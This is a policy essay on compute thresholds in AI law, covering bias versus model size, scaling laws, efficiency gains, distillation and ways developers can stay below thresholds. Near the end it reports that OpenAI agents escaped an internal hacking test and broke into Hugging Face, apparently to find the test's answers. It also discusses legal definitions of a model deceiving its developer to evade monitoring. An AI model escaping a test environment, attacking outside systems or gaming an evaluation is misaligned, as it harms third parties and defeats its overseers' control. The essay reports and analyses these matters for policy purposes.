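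Critics therefore disagree about whether size is harmful or mostly irrelevant. If size is irrelevant, a law should ignore it. If large, carelessly collected datasets cause harm, a rule triggered by size could help, but it would need a much lower threshold than 10^25 and different requirements for developers. The EU's basic rules for general-purpose models already do a little of this by using a lower indicator of 10^23 and requiring a summary of training data.

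### Are larger models more biased?

Experiments give no simple answer. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found one kind of prejudice that tended to grow with size while another shrank. They gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. In one version of the test, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, so that only the dialect differed. For each of 37 adjectives, the researchers calculated:

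association = average of log (probability after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

They then took the adjectives that Americans most associated with African Americans in a 1933 study, such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and subtracted the average association of all the other adjectives from theirs. Zero would mean that the dialect was no more associated with the stereotype than with the other adjectives.

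In Google's T5 family, the score rose from 0.005 for a model with 60 million parameters to 0.113 for one with 2.8 billion. This means the dialect raised the probability of the stereotyped adjectives, relative to the others, by about 0.5% in the smallest model and 12% in the largest. The increase was about 21% for GPT-3.5, the largest model in the size comparison. When the researchers mentioned race directly, the T5 score instead fell as the models grew, from 0.088 to −0.091. A test that used only direct mentions of race would therefore have shown the larger models improving.

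This trend did not hold in every model family, although Hofmann and colleagues call it clear. Four versions of GPT-2 scored between 0.087 and 0.105, with no steady rise over a thirteenfold increase in parameters. The trend also rests partly on comparing GPT-3.5 with older models that differed from it in more than size.

The prejudice could affect decisions. In hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence, GPT-4 convicted about 50% of defendants who used African American English and 35% of those who used standard English. The gap was about 18 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 4 for GPT-2. Software that reads job applications could react to dialect in a similar way.

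#### More data had opposite effects

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared models of the same size trained on two public datasets, one with 400 million captioned images and the other with 2 billion. An earlier study by Birhane and colleagues had found that hateful, aggressive or targeted captions were nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset.

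The researchers used standardised portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, and had the models choose the best of eight labels for each portrait. One label was "human being", and the other seven included "animal", "thief" and "criminal". The table shows how often two of the models chose "criminal".

| Model and people shown | Trained on 400 million images | Trained on 2 billion images |
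|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (150 million parameters), Black men | 89% | 49% |
| Smaller model, white men | 63% | 27% |
| Larger model (428 million parameters), Black men | 12% | 77% |
| Larger model, white men | 8% | 61% |

More data made the smaller model much less likely to label people as criminals, but it made the larger model much more likely to do so. With the smaller dataset, the larger model was far less likely than the smaller one to call a Black man a criminal, but with the larger dataset it was more likely to. With either dataset, both models chose the label more often for Black men than for white men.

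Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results. The models also had to pick a label even if none fitted well. The study is good evidence that adding data does not automatically remove bias, but weaker evidence that scale generally causes bias.

Training these models took far less compute than the thresholds. The larger one needed about 175 billion operations per image, and the version trained on 2 billion images processed about 32 billion samples. Multiplying these two figures together, and then by 3 to include the backward pass, gives about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of the EU threshold.

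#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer tests found little or no effect of size. *StereoTales* (2026) counted harmful associations in open-ended text from 23 language models. The median was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones, consistent with size making no difference. Models that users rated as more capable produced slightly more harmful associations, but the result was borderline. *Melange* (2026) tested 23 models that handle both images and text, and found that architecture and training choices mattered more than the number of parameters.

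*CoBia* (2025) used a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which removes many of the differences between developers. It placed models in made-up conversations designed to bring out biases that don't normally show. Bias had no clear relationship with size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the model with 32 billion did best for no obvious reason. If all the models trained on the roughly 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the family, their training compute ranged from about 3 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest was therefore just below the EU threshold, which makes this test more relevant to the law than most.

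*AesBiasBench* (2025) tested models for stereotypes when they judged the beauty of images for people of different identities. In the InternVL2.5 family, bias fell steadily as model size increased from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters. The study suggests that the larger models may have had broader and more balanced training data, in which case size itself may explain little of the decline.

Whether bias increases with model size can depend on how it is tested. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured gender, racial and religious bias on five tests. Bias rose significantly with the number of parameters in 9 of the 15 combinations when models compared groups directly, but in only one when they considered each group separately. For race on the StereoSet test, the correlation between bias and parameter count was 0.80 with direct comparison and 0.39 without. An employer might therefore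 see a stronger effect of size when asking a model to rank applicants against each other than when asking it to score them separately, though the study did not test hiring.

Larger models may also be better at recognising what a test is about. *McBE* (2025), a set of Chinese-language tests, cites four earlier studies in which larger models were more biased, but found that larger models did better at tasks that required understanding bias. Models can also avoid a biased answer by declining to answer. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) therefore includes a version of its test in which models must choose an answer.

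A government could not find the most biased models by counting compute. For this kind of harm, the second step of the argument fails. But bias is a tendency that requires very little skill, whereas a model needs skill to break into a well-defended computer network or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Capability could therefore be a good guide to these harms even if it is a poor guide to bias.

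### The reply: a filter for one class of risk

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend thresholds on this basis. The two work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, but gave their own views to experts advising California. They argue that policies on algorithmic discrimination concern "a meaningfully different subset of systems, actors, and tradeoffs" from policies on threats such as cyberattacks. Different problems therefore call for different criteria, and a law aimed at one problem need not account for every kind of harm.

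Other laws follow the same reasoning. A fire code may require extra staircases in tall buildings because height creates some additional dangers. This doesn't imply that fires in small houses are harmless, and other rules can require smoke alarms in houses.

Arnold and Bernardo rely on the claim that the models trained with the most compute are generally the most capable, the most likely to be widely used in new settings and the most likely to develop abilities that create unusual risks. They accept that capability tests track risk better than compute does, and recommend using compute as an initial filter before such tests. They compare a threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is useful even though nothing special happens at 66.

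Small systems that discriminate or identify faces disprove the claim that only large models are dangerous, but a threshold law doesn't depend on that claim, so most of the logical objection fails. The critics' recommendations support this reading, since van der Geest would leave compute some role, as would Frazier and Reddie.

The reply is weaker for laws that cover only models above a compute threshold. SB 53 assumes, in practice, that models below its threshold, including small ones specialised in biology, pose too little catastrophic risk to need its duties. Newsom's warning about specialised models applies to SB 53, which he later signed. The EU assumes less, because the Commission can designate a general-purpose model that is below the EU's threshold.

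The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, as well as on public health and safety. Discrimination by a very capable and widely used model could therefore count as a systemic risk, so a defender of the Act cannot say that its threshold has nothing to do with discrimination. But the experiments on bias give little reason to think that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a good way to identify biased models. For discrimination, the threshold makes more sense as a measure of how much harm a widely used model could spread than of how biased it is.

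### The charge about priorities

A critic can accept all of this and still think that governments have chosen the wrong problem. Arnold and Bernardo show that a frontier law and a discrimination law can coexist, but not that legislators will pass both or pay for both. A discrimination law would give people little protection if the government hired no one to enforce it.

Hooker applies this argument to government staff, noting that governments have a severe shortage of people with technical experience in AI. Cohere applies it to companies, whose safety teams might spend their time on hypothetical risks instead of reducing bias or misinformation. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither work measures how much time or money the thresholds have diverted. The recent history of AI laws offers little evidence that rules for large models displaced rules for small systems.

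Diverting resources would not necessarily be a mistake either. A government could reasonably assign scarce experts to preventing an unlikely event that might kill thousands of people, even while a hiring program is treating applicants unfairly. How many it should assign depends on three things that a compute threshold doesn't measure: how likely the catastrophe is, how much the rules would reduce that likelihood, and how well the same experts could have dealt with the hiring program.

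Both sides want governments to state what a threshold is for. Hooker wants them to specify which risks it is meant to reduce, and Arnold and Bernardo recommend writing a law's purpose into the text so that officials can update the threshold without extending it to unrelated problems. SB 53 partly does this by defining catastrophic risk. Voters can see from the definition that the law is not meant to prevent discrimination, and can ask their representatives which measures are meant to do so.

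## The case for compute as a proxy for capability

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept that training compute is a poor measure of danger, as long as it picks out the models that most need a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the fullest version of this case, arguing that training compute has six useful properties: it tracks capability and therefore risk, it is easy to measure, developers can't cut it without getting a worse model, they know it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with a developer's budget. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives almost the same list, but Lennart Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent support.

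### What scaling laws predict

The claim that compute tracks capability rests on scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log(probability), using the natural logarithm and the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better guesses. In its simplest form, a scaling law is:

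loss = (k ÷ C)^a

Here C is training compute, and researchers estimate the constants k and a from experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at about 0.05 for language models. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and one trained with ten times the compute would give it about 17%.

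The scaling law holds only if the developer increases the model's parameters and training data together, so a shortage of good text could end the trend. Within those limits it works well. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from the results of smaller models.

As Hooker objected, a scaling law for loss can't predict the specific abilities that worry regulators, and some of these abilities appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic. Scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/500 of the EU threshold.

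Some researchers think that such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3% of the answers right (0.5^5), and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get about 59% (0.9^5). The test score rises sharply, although the underlying skill may have improved gradually.

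This may well explain many of the jumps, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because an attempt to break into a network either succeeds or fails. To forecast success, someone would have to work out in advance which gradual skill to measure and how much of it an attacker needs.

The last link, from capability to risk, is even weaker. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an emergency. A more capable model can do more damage if it fails, because people rely on it more heavily, but it may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

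They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler cite Hooker, their main opponent, on this point. The two sides disagree less about how good the proxy is than about how a government may use it. The defenders need compute only to pick out the few models most likely to have an ability that no earlier model had, not to rank every model correctly. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That is decent evidence for using compute to find the most advanced general-purpose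 models, but it doesn't apply to specialised ones.

### Measuring compute and checking the figure

Developers can easily calculate training compute, and a figure such as 10^25 operations means the same amount of compute in any year. A capability test, by contrast, can become useless within a year or two if every new model gets nearly full marks.

The weak point is deciding which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known scaling laws describe pre-training, and that measuring a model again after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning would make little difference, since it usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at around 200%.

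Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, which can take little extra compute, can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators allow for future improvements of this kind with a roughly tenfold safety margin.

The case for ignoring later training has also become weaker. Transformer acknowledged a worry that models like OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, were making training compute less important. It suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. The EU and California count later training as well as pre-training. This looks like the better choice, because otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage.

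#### Before training starts

Because developers can estimate training compute in advance, a law can require precautions before training begins, such as securing the developer's computers to prevent theft of the model during training. The estimate covers only the size of the training run, though, and the developer may not know what the model can do until long after training ends.

#### Checks by outsiders

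Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and they can convert those hours into a maximum number of operations without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take at least 5,300 A100s for ten weeks, which a cloud company would notice. It would take more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

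But the bill doesn't show what the chips were doing. The customer might have trained one large model or fifty small ones, or run a model to answer questions from the public. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to check its figures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for cloud companies to report usage and for the chips themselves to verify it. The EU and state laws start from developers' own reports.

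Transformer argues that serious cheating is unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for a company with investors, customers and many employees who know the truth, but less so for a government's secret project, which a law on commercial developers might not cover anyway.

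### Avoiding the threshold

A developer could deliberately make its model do badly on a capability test and still have a capable model to sell. Compute is harder to cheat on because, with the same design and training method, a company that stays under the threshold gets a less capable model. Better methods weaken this link over time by getting more capability from the same compute. Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the distinction matters little to a regulator worried about what a model can do.

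Companies can also look for gaps in the counting rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises the possibility that a company could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Three models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would use 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but each would fall below the EU threshold if regulators counted them separately. Developers might also outsource part of the work or use data centres in a country with laxer rules. The article mentions monitoring compute use below the threshold and adding other criteria to the law as possible remedies.

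### Cost and the burden on small companies

Because compute is expensive, a high threshold automatically excludes most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume a low rental price for chips and exclude staff and experiments, which helps explain why the European Commission's estimate for 10^25 is higher, at tens of millions of euros.

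Transformer's main defence of compute thresholds is that only a handful of the largest developers have to test their models for dangerous capabilities. It argues that if governments judged models by their actual risks, as critics want, every new model would have to be tested, which many start-ups couldn't afford. Transformer assumes that the threshold will slowly rise.

Unless the threshold rises, the protection it provides gradually disappears as compute gets cheaper. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. At that rate, the price of a given amount of compute falls tenfold in about seven years, so a training run of 10^26 operations would cost as much in 2031 as one of 10^25 did in 2024.

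In October 2026, a draft safety bill written by Anthropic began circulating in the US Congress. It would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the criticism on 30 November, saying that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

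Sacks and Transformer disagree less than they seem to. Sacks objects mainly to where the threshold is set. He said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, and Transformer defended thresholds because they can limit rules to those companies.

Legislators can also measure a developer's financial means directly. During the debate on SB 53, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to the compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A law with a revenue test doesn't need compute to identify who can afford to comply, so the argument for compute has to rest on its other properties.

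### A first filter

Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold should have to tell the government about the model and study its risks. The results of those studies should then determine which safety measures the law requires. A few precautions, such as tight security, can start earlier if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

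Other laws already use size thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, fit compute into a larger scheme with three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
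| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act | Select models for closer examination |
| Capability | What the model can do | A model can give an amateur real help with a biological weapon | Trigger safety measures before the developer goes ahead |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours | Help to decide where the capability thresholds should be |

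In theory, a risk threshold would be the best basis for decisions, since it measures what people care about. Aviation regulators can use one because they have long experience of how aircraft fail. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are still too unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But a capability threshold can only be applied once there is a model to test, so compute remains the way to choose which models to examine first.

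Biden's executive order followed this approach closely, because it mostly required companies to report. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models above the threshold to reduce systemic risks and protect their models from theft. Heim and Koessler think these requirements can still fit their scheme if the code of practice ties the measures to test results. They also welcome the developer's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. SB 53 gives developers no such right, but it mostly requires disclosure and doesn't prescribe particular safeguards.

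Like Arnold and Bernardo, Heim and Koessler would leave discrimination mainly to other rules. They say that most rules on AI should not depend on compute, so a government that adopted only their threshold would ignore much of their advice.

### Misses and false alarms

A compute threshold works like a medical screening test. It is a cheap way to decide which models to examine properly, but it can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. How often it does so depends on what the regulator is looking for.

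Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models and a threshold flags the 40 trained with the most compute. Twenty of the 1,000 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and nearly all of these are very large. Three hundred of the 1,000 treat job applicants unfairly, which is unrelated to how much compute was used to train them.

| | Could help make a biological weapon | Unfair to job applicants |
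|---|---|---|
| Models with the problem | 20 | 300 |
| Flagged and have the problem | 18 | 12 |
| Missed | 2 | 288 |
| False alarms | 22 | 28 |
| Share of problem models caught | 90% | 4% |

The filter works well for biological weapons. Testers examine 40 models instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. For unfairness, it catches 4% of the unfair models, which is also the share of all models it flags, so choosing models at random would work just as well. The same is true for any property unrelated to compute. The experiments on bias and model size found no consistent relationship, so a real threshold would probably do little better than random selection at finding biased models.

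A compute threshold would be worse than random selection at catching narrow systems. It would catch none like Rotterdam's welfare model, which could never have crossed such a threshold. Transformer concedes that thresholds are "poorly suited" to racial bias and to sexual imagery made without consent, and says these problems need other rules.

The real filter probably does worse on biological weapons than the invented one, because some dangerous models are small and specialised. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers had it look for the most toxic ones instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

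A lower threshold for biology, like the 10^23 in Biden's order, would not clearly solve this. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many developers could cross a threshold low enough to be useful. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is little research on whether scaling laws apply to them. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools.

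Lowering any threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. A government could choose sensibly between the two if it knew how common each was, but under the present laws it will mostly learn about the false alarms. Doctors can find out how many cases a screening test misses by fully examining some of the people it cleared. None of the threshold laws requires developers to run similar checks on models just under the threshold. If a regulator tested a random sample of those models each year, it would learn how many dangerous ones the threshold misses, at a small fraction of the cost of testing every model.

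### How many models the thresholds capture

In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to forecast how these numbers will grow.

They first projected that the world's total use of compute for AI would grow about fourfold each year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

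| Threshold | Estimate for April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 (American states) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecasts imply that the number of models above the EU threshold will grow more than fivefold, and the number above the American threshold about fortyfold. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models added each year to rise.

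The number of models that the laws regulate will differ from these totals. Some of the models counted will be available only in countries such as China, and others may not count as general-purpose. On the other hand, the Epoch AI database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. The forecast also counts models rather than companies. One developer could release ten models, and its later safety reports should be easier to prepare than its first.

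A threshold that moved with the frontier would capture far fewer models than a fixed one. If a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, the median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth. Heim and Koessler think the EU AI Act already leans toward a moving threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

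The fixed thresholds have already shifted relative to the frontier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU threshold covered the leading models and the American one covered only future models. If Sacks is right that leading models now use about 10^27, the American threshold is now roughly where the EU's was in 2024 relative to the frontier. The EU's has fallen into the range below the frontier, which Heim and Koessler considered a very cautious place for a threshold and the one most likely to produce false alarms.

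Whether a government should raise the thresholds depends on why it worries about the leading models. If it mainly wants to spot new abilities when they first appear, it can stop examining older models once it understands them, so raising the threshold over time makes sense. But a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when much larger models exist. It would become less dangerous only if society had built better defences in the meantime, and training compute does not measure those defences.

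## Capable models trained below the thresholds

A compute threshold works as a first filter only while the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. This was true of the leading language models in 2024. It has since become doubtful at the American threshold of 10^26 operations, because developers have found several ways to improve a model's capabilities while adding few or no operations to the training total that is counted.

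### More capability from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. Most improvements to it are small, but their effects multiply. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, policy writer Dean Ball mentions a training method said to save up to 10% of compute. Ten separate savings of that size would reduce the compute a developer needs to about 35% of the original amount (0.9^10).

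Suppose that efficiency triples every year, and that a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach some dangerous level of skill. After t years, a developer would need:

10^26 ÷ 3^t operations

After two years, training a model with the same skill would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. This later model would be as dangerous as the first, but California would regulate only the first. A few weeks later, developers could reach the same skill without crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations either.

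Tripling is close to a widely used estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to the same example.

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Needed after two years |
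|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Some comparisons suggest even faster progress. Ball points out in a second 2024 essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that 18 months after GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key tests. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, as was done for Llama 3 8B, takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. That is nearly a 30-fold reduction, or about ninefold per year. It probably overstates the gain, since a small model can match a large one on familiar tests and still know fewer facts or fail more often at unusual tasks.

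A single rate may also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gains since 2012 came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Small models improved much more slowly. If so, we can learn little about models trained with around 10^23 operations from a rate measured on models trained with around 10^26.

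Efficiency gains alone don't stop a threshold from covering the best models, because a company with a lot of compute can use a better method to train a still better model and keep its lead. The gains mainly help other developers reach capabilities that the leaders had a year or two earlier. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were below 10^26 operations in 2025, but they were much easier to hijack than similar American models in US government tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

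#### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a test. The model attempts the problems, and training strengthens whatever led to its successes. The EU and California both count this computation toward their thresholds, but they give every operation the same weight, even if an operation of reinforcement learning adds far more skill than one of pre-training.

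Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, a model trained with 10^25 operations might perform like an unimproved model trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The upper end is twice the American threshold.

#### More computation at the time of use

A user can also let a finished model work for longer on each problem. OpenAI's o1 models, first released in September 2024, do better with more time. SB 1047, the frontier bill that Newsom vetoed that month, was meant to regulate the next generation of models, but Ball thought it probably would not have covered the first two o1 models.

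A user can also make a model much more effective, without adding to its training compute, by having it attempt a task many times. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time and can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. In practice a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so the real gain would be smaller. The gain also depends partly on how many attempts the user can pay for.

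#### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher's answers are usually cleaner and more detailed than text from the internet, so the student learns more from each token. If the teacher's probabilities for other possible tokens are also available, the student can learn which wrong answers were nearly right.

Imagine a teacher that took 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. It writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 30 billion parameters:

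- Writing the text takes 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations.
- Training the student takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 operations.

The EU would count the student's training and the production of its private synthetic data, but not the 10^26 operations used to train the teacher. The student's total is therefore 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. California's definition covers the student's own training and later modifications, so it also seems to leave out the teacher. New York's original law had a provision addressing this problem, but the legislature removed it.

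A student model rarely surpasses its teacher by copying it, so a regulator that has examined the teacher will have a good idea of what the student might be able to do. This works only if the teacher was above the threshold and the regulator knows that the student was trained to copy it. In that case the threshold still gives some warning, but it puts no duties on the student's developer, who may have removed the teacher's safeguards or never copied them.

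### Ball's case that thresholds age quickly

Ball's main objection is that a compute threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do to reduce costs. Many laws use a company's size to decide how strictly to regulate it. American banking law, for example, puts heavier duties on banks with more assets, but banks still want to grow.

The extra incentive is probably weak for most developers. A company that can halve the cost of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars already has a strong reason to do so. The threshold could matter more to a company planning to use slightly more than 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports worries about a "regulatory cliff", where companies stay just below the compute threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue test. A developer that stayed just below the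 threshold would lose little capability, since a small cut in compute reduces performance only slightly.

Ball also describes a dilemma. If a government keeps the threshold fixed, the rules eventually cover much of the industry as compute becomes cheaper. If it raises the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities with less compute but have none of the duties. He thought raising the threshold would add little safety, because the few companies still covered already took safety seriously and tested their models thoroughly.

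No single number resolves the dilemma, because falling prices are a reason to raise the threshold and better methods are a reason to lower it. Ball's confidence in the largest companies looks much less justified after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in 2026. His remark that advanced AI had caused few obvious harms is also out of date.

Ball's argument about decentralised training is narrower and concerns a reporting rule for cloud companies. If a developer can split a training run among several data centres, each may handle too little of it to have to report it. Hyperdimensional suggests that as few as three or four pieces might be enough. But SB 53 counts the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting a large run would hide it without exempting the developer from the threshold. Ball doubted that a leading American company would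 try this, and noted that the technique was hard and its limits unknown.

The laws are harder to apply to model merging. Ball cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, which combined existing open models into one that scored better than any of them. The merging took very little compute. If a regulator counted only the merging, the new model would appear to have almost no training compute. Counting the compute used to train every ancestor model would require records that the developer may not have.

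Ball accepted compute-based reporting requirements for models near the frontier, and called thresholds a reasonable approximation of "the models we expect the four largest companies in AI to train". This is close to Heim and Koessler's first filter. But he objected to basing more expensive duties on thresholds, which he expected to last only a few years.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had been trained with less than 10^26 operations. He gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which models he meant or how far below the threshold they were.

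If McCandlish is right, this is a more serious failure than a small developer catching up after two years. Some of the most capable models would not be "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though California's definition would include Grok 3, which is nearly two years old.

The claim is plausible. By the formula for training compute, a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token could train on 80 trillion tokens, five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and stay just under 10^26 operations. With more efficient methods, a frontier model could need far fewer tokens.

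Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, which seems to contradict McCandlish. Both could be right if other companies use much more compute than Anthropic, or if Sacks and McCandlish are counting different stages of training. But if one company needs 10^27 operations to match another's results with less than 10^26, compute is a poor way to compare even the best models. The European Commission should be able to find out how much compute these models used, because developers must notify it about every model above 10^25 that they offer in the EU.

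The legal consequences for Anthropic are probably limited. McCandlish said "most" models, so at least one may exceed 10^26. One is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, which would still have to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so Anthropic could omit the report for a model below the threshold, however capable. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company might not.

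Missing such models also undermines the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Some unnecessary paperwork about old models does much less harm to that purpose than the lack of a report on a new model that can do something no earlier model could.

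California could have kept more flexibility in SB 53. According to the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, partly by excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed independent audits and a power for the attorney general to make adjustments by regulation. The first yearly review of the law's definitions will have to deal with two problems. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as protection against covering too many developers as compute gets cheaper, whereas the Carnegie Endowment presents it as protection against missing efficient models.

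### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California judged that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Here "threshold" most likely refers to how serious an incident must be, not to training compute.

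SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the break-in did not cause harm of that kind. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if two further conditions hold:

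- **The setting.** The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so an attack on an outside company arguably met this condition.
- **The risk.** The incident must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

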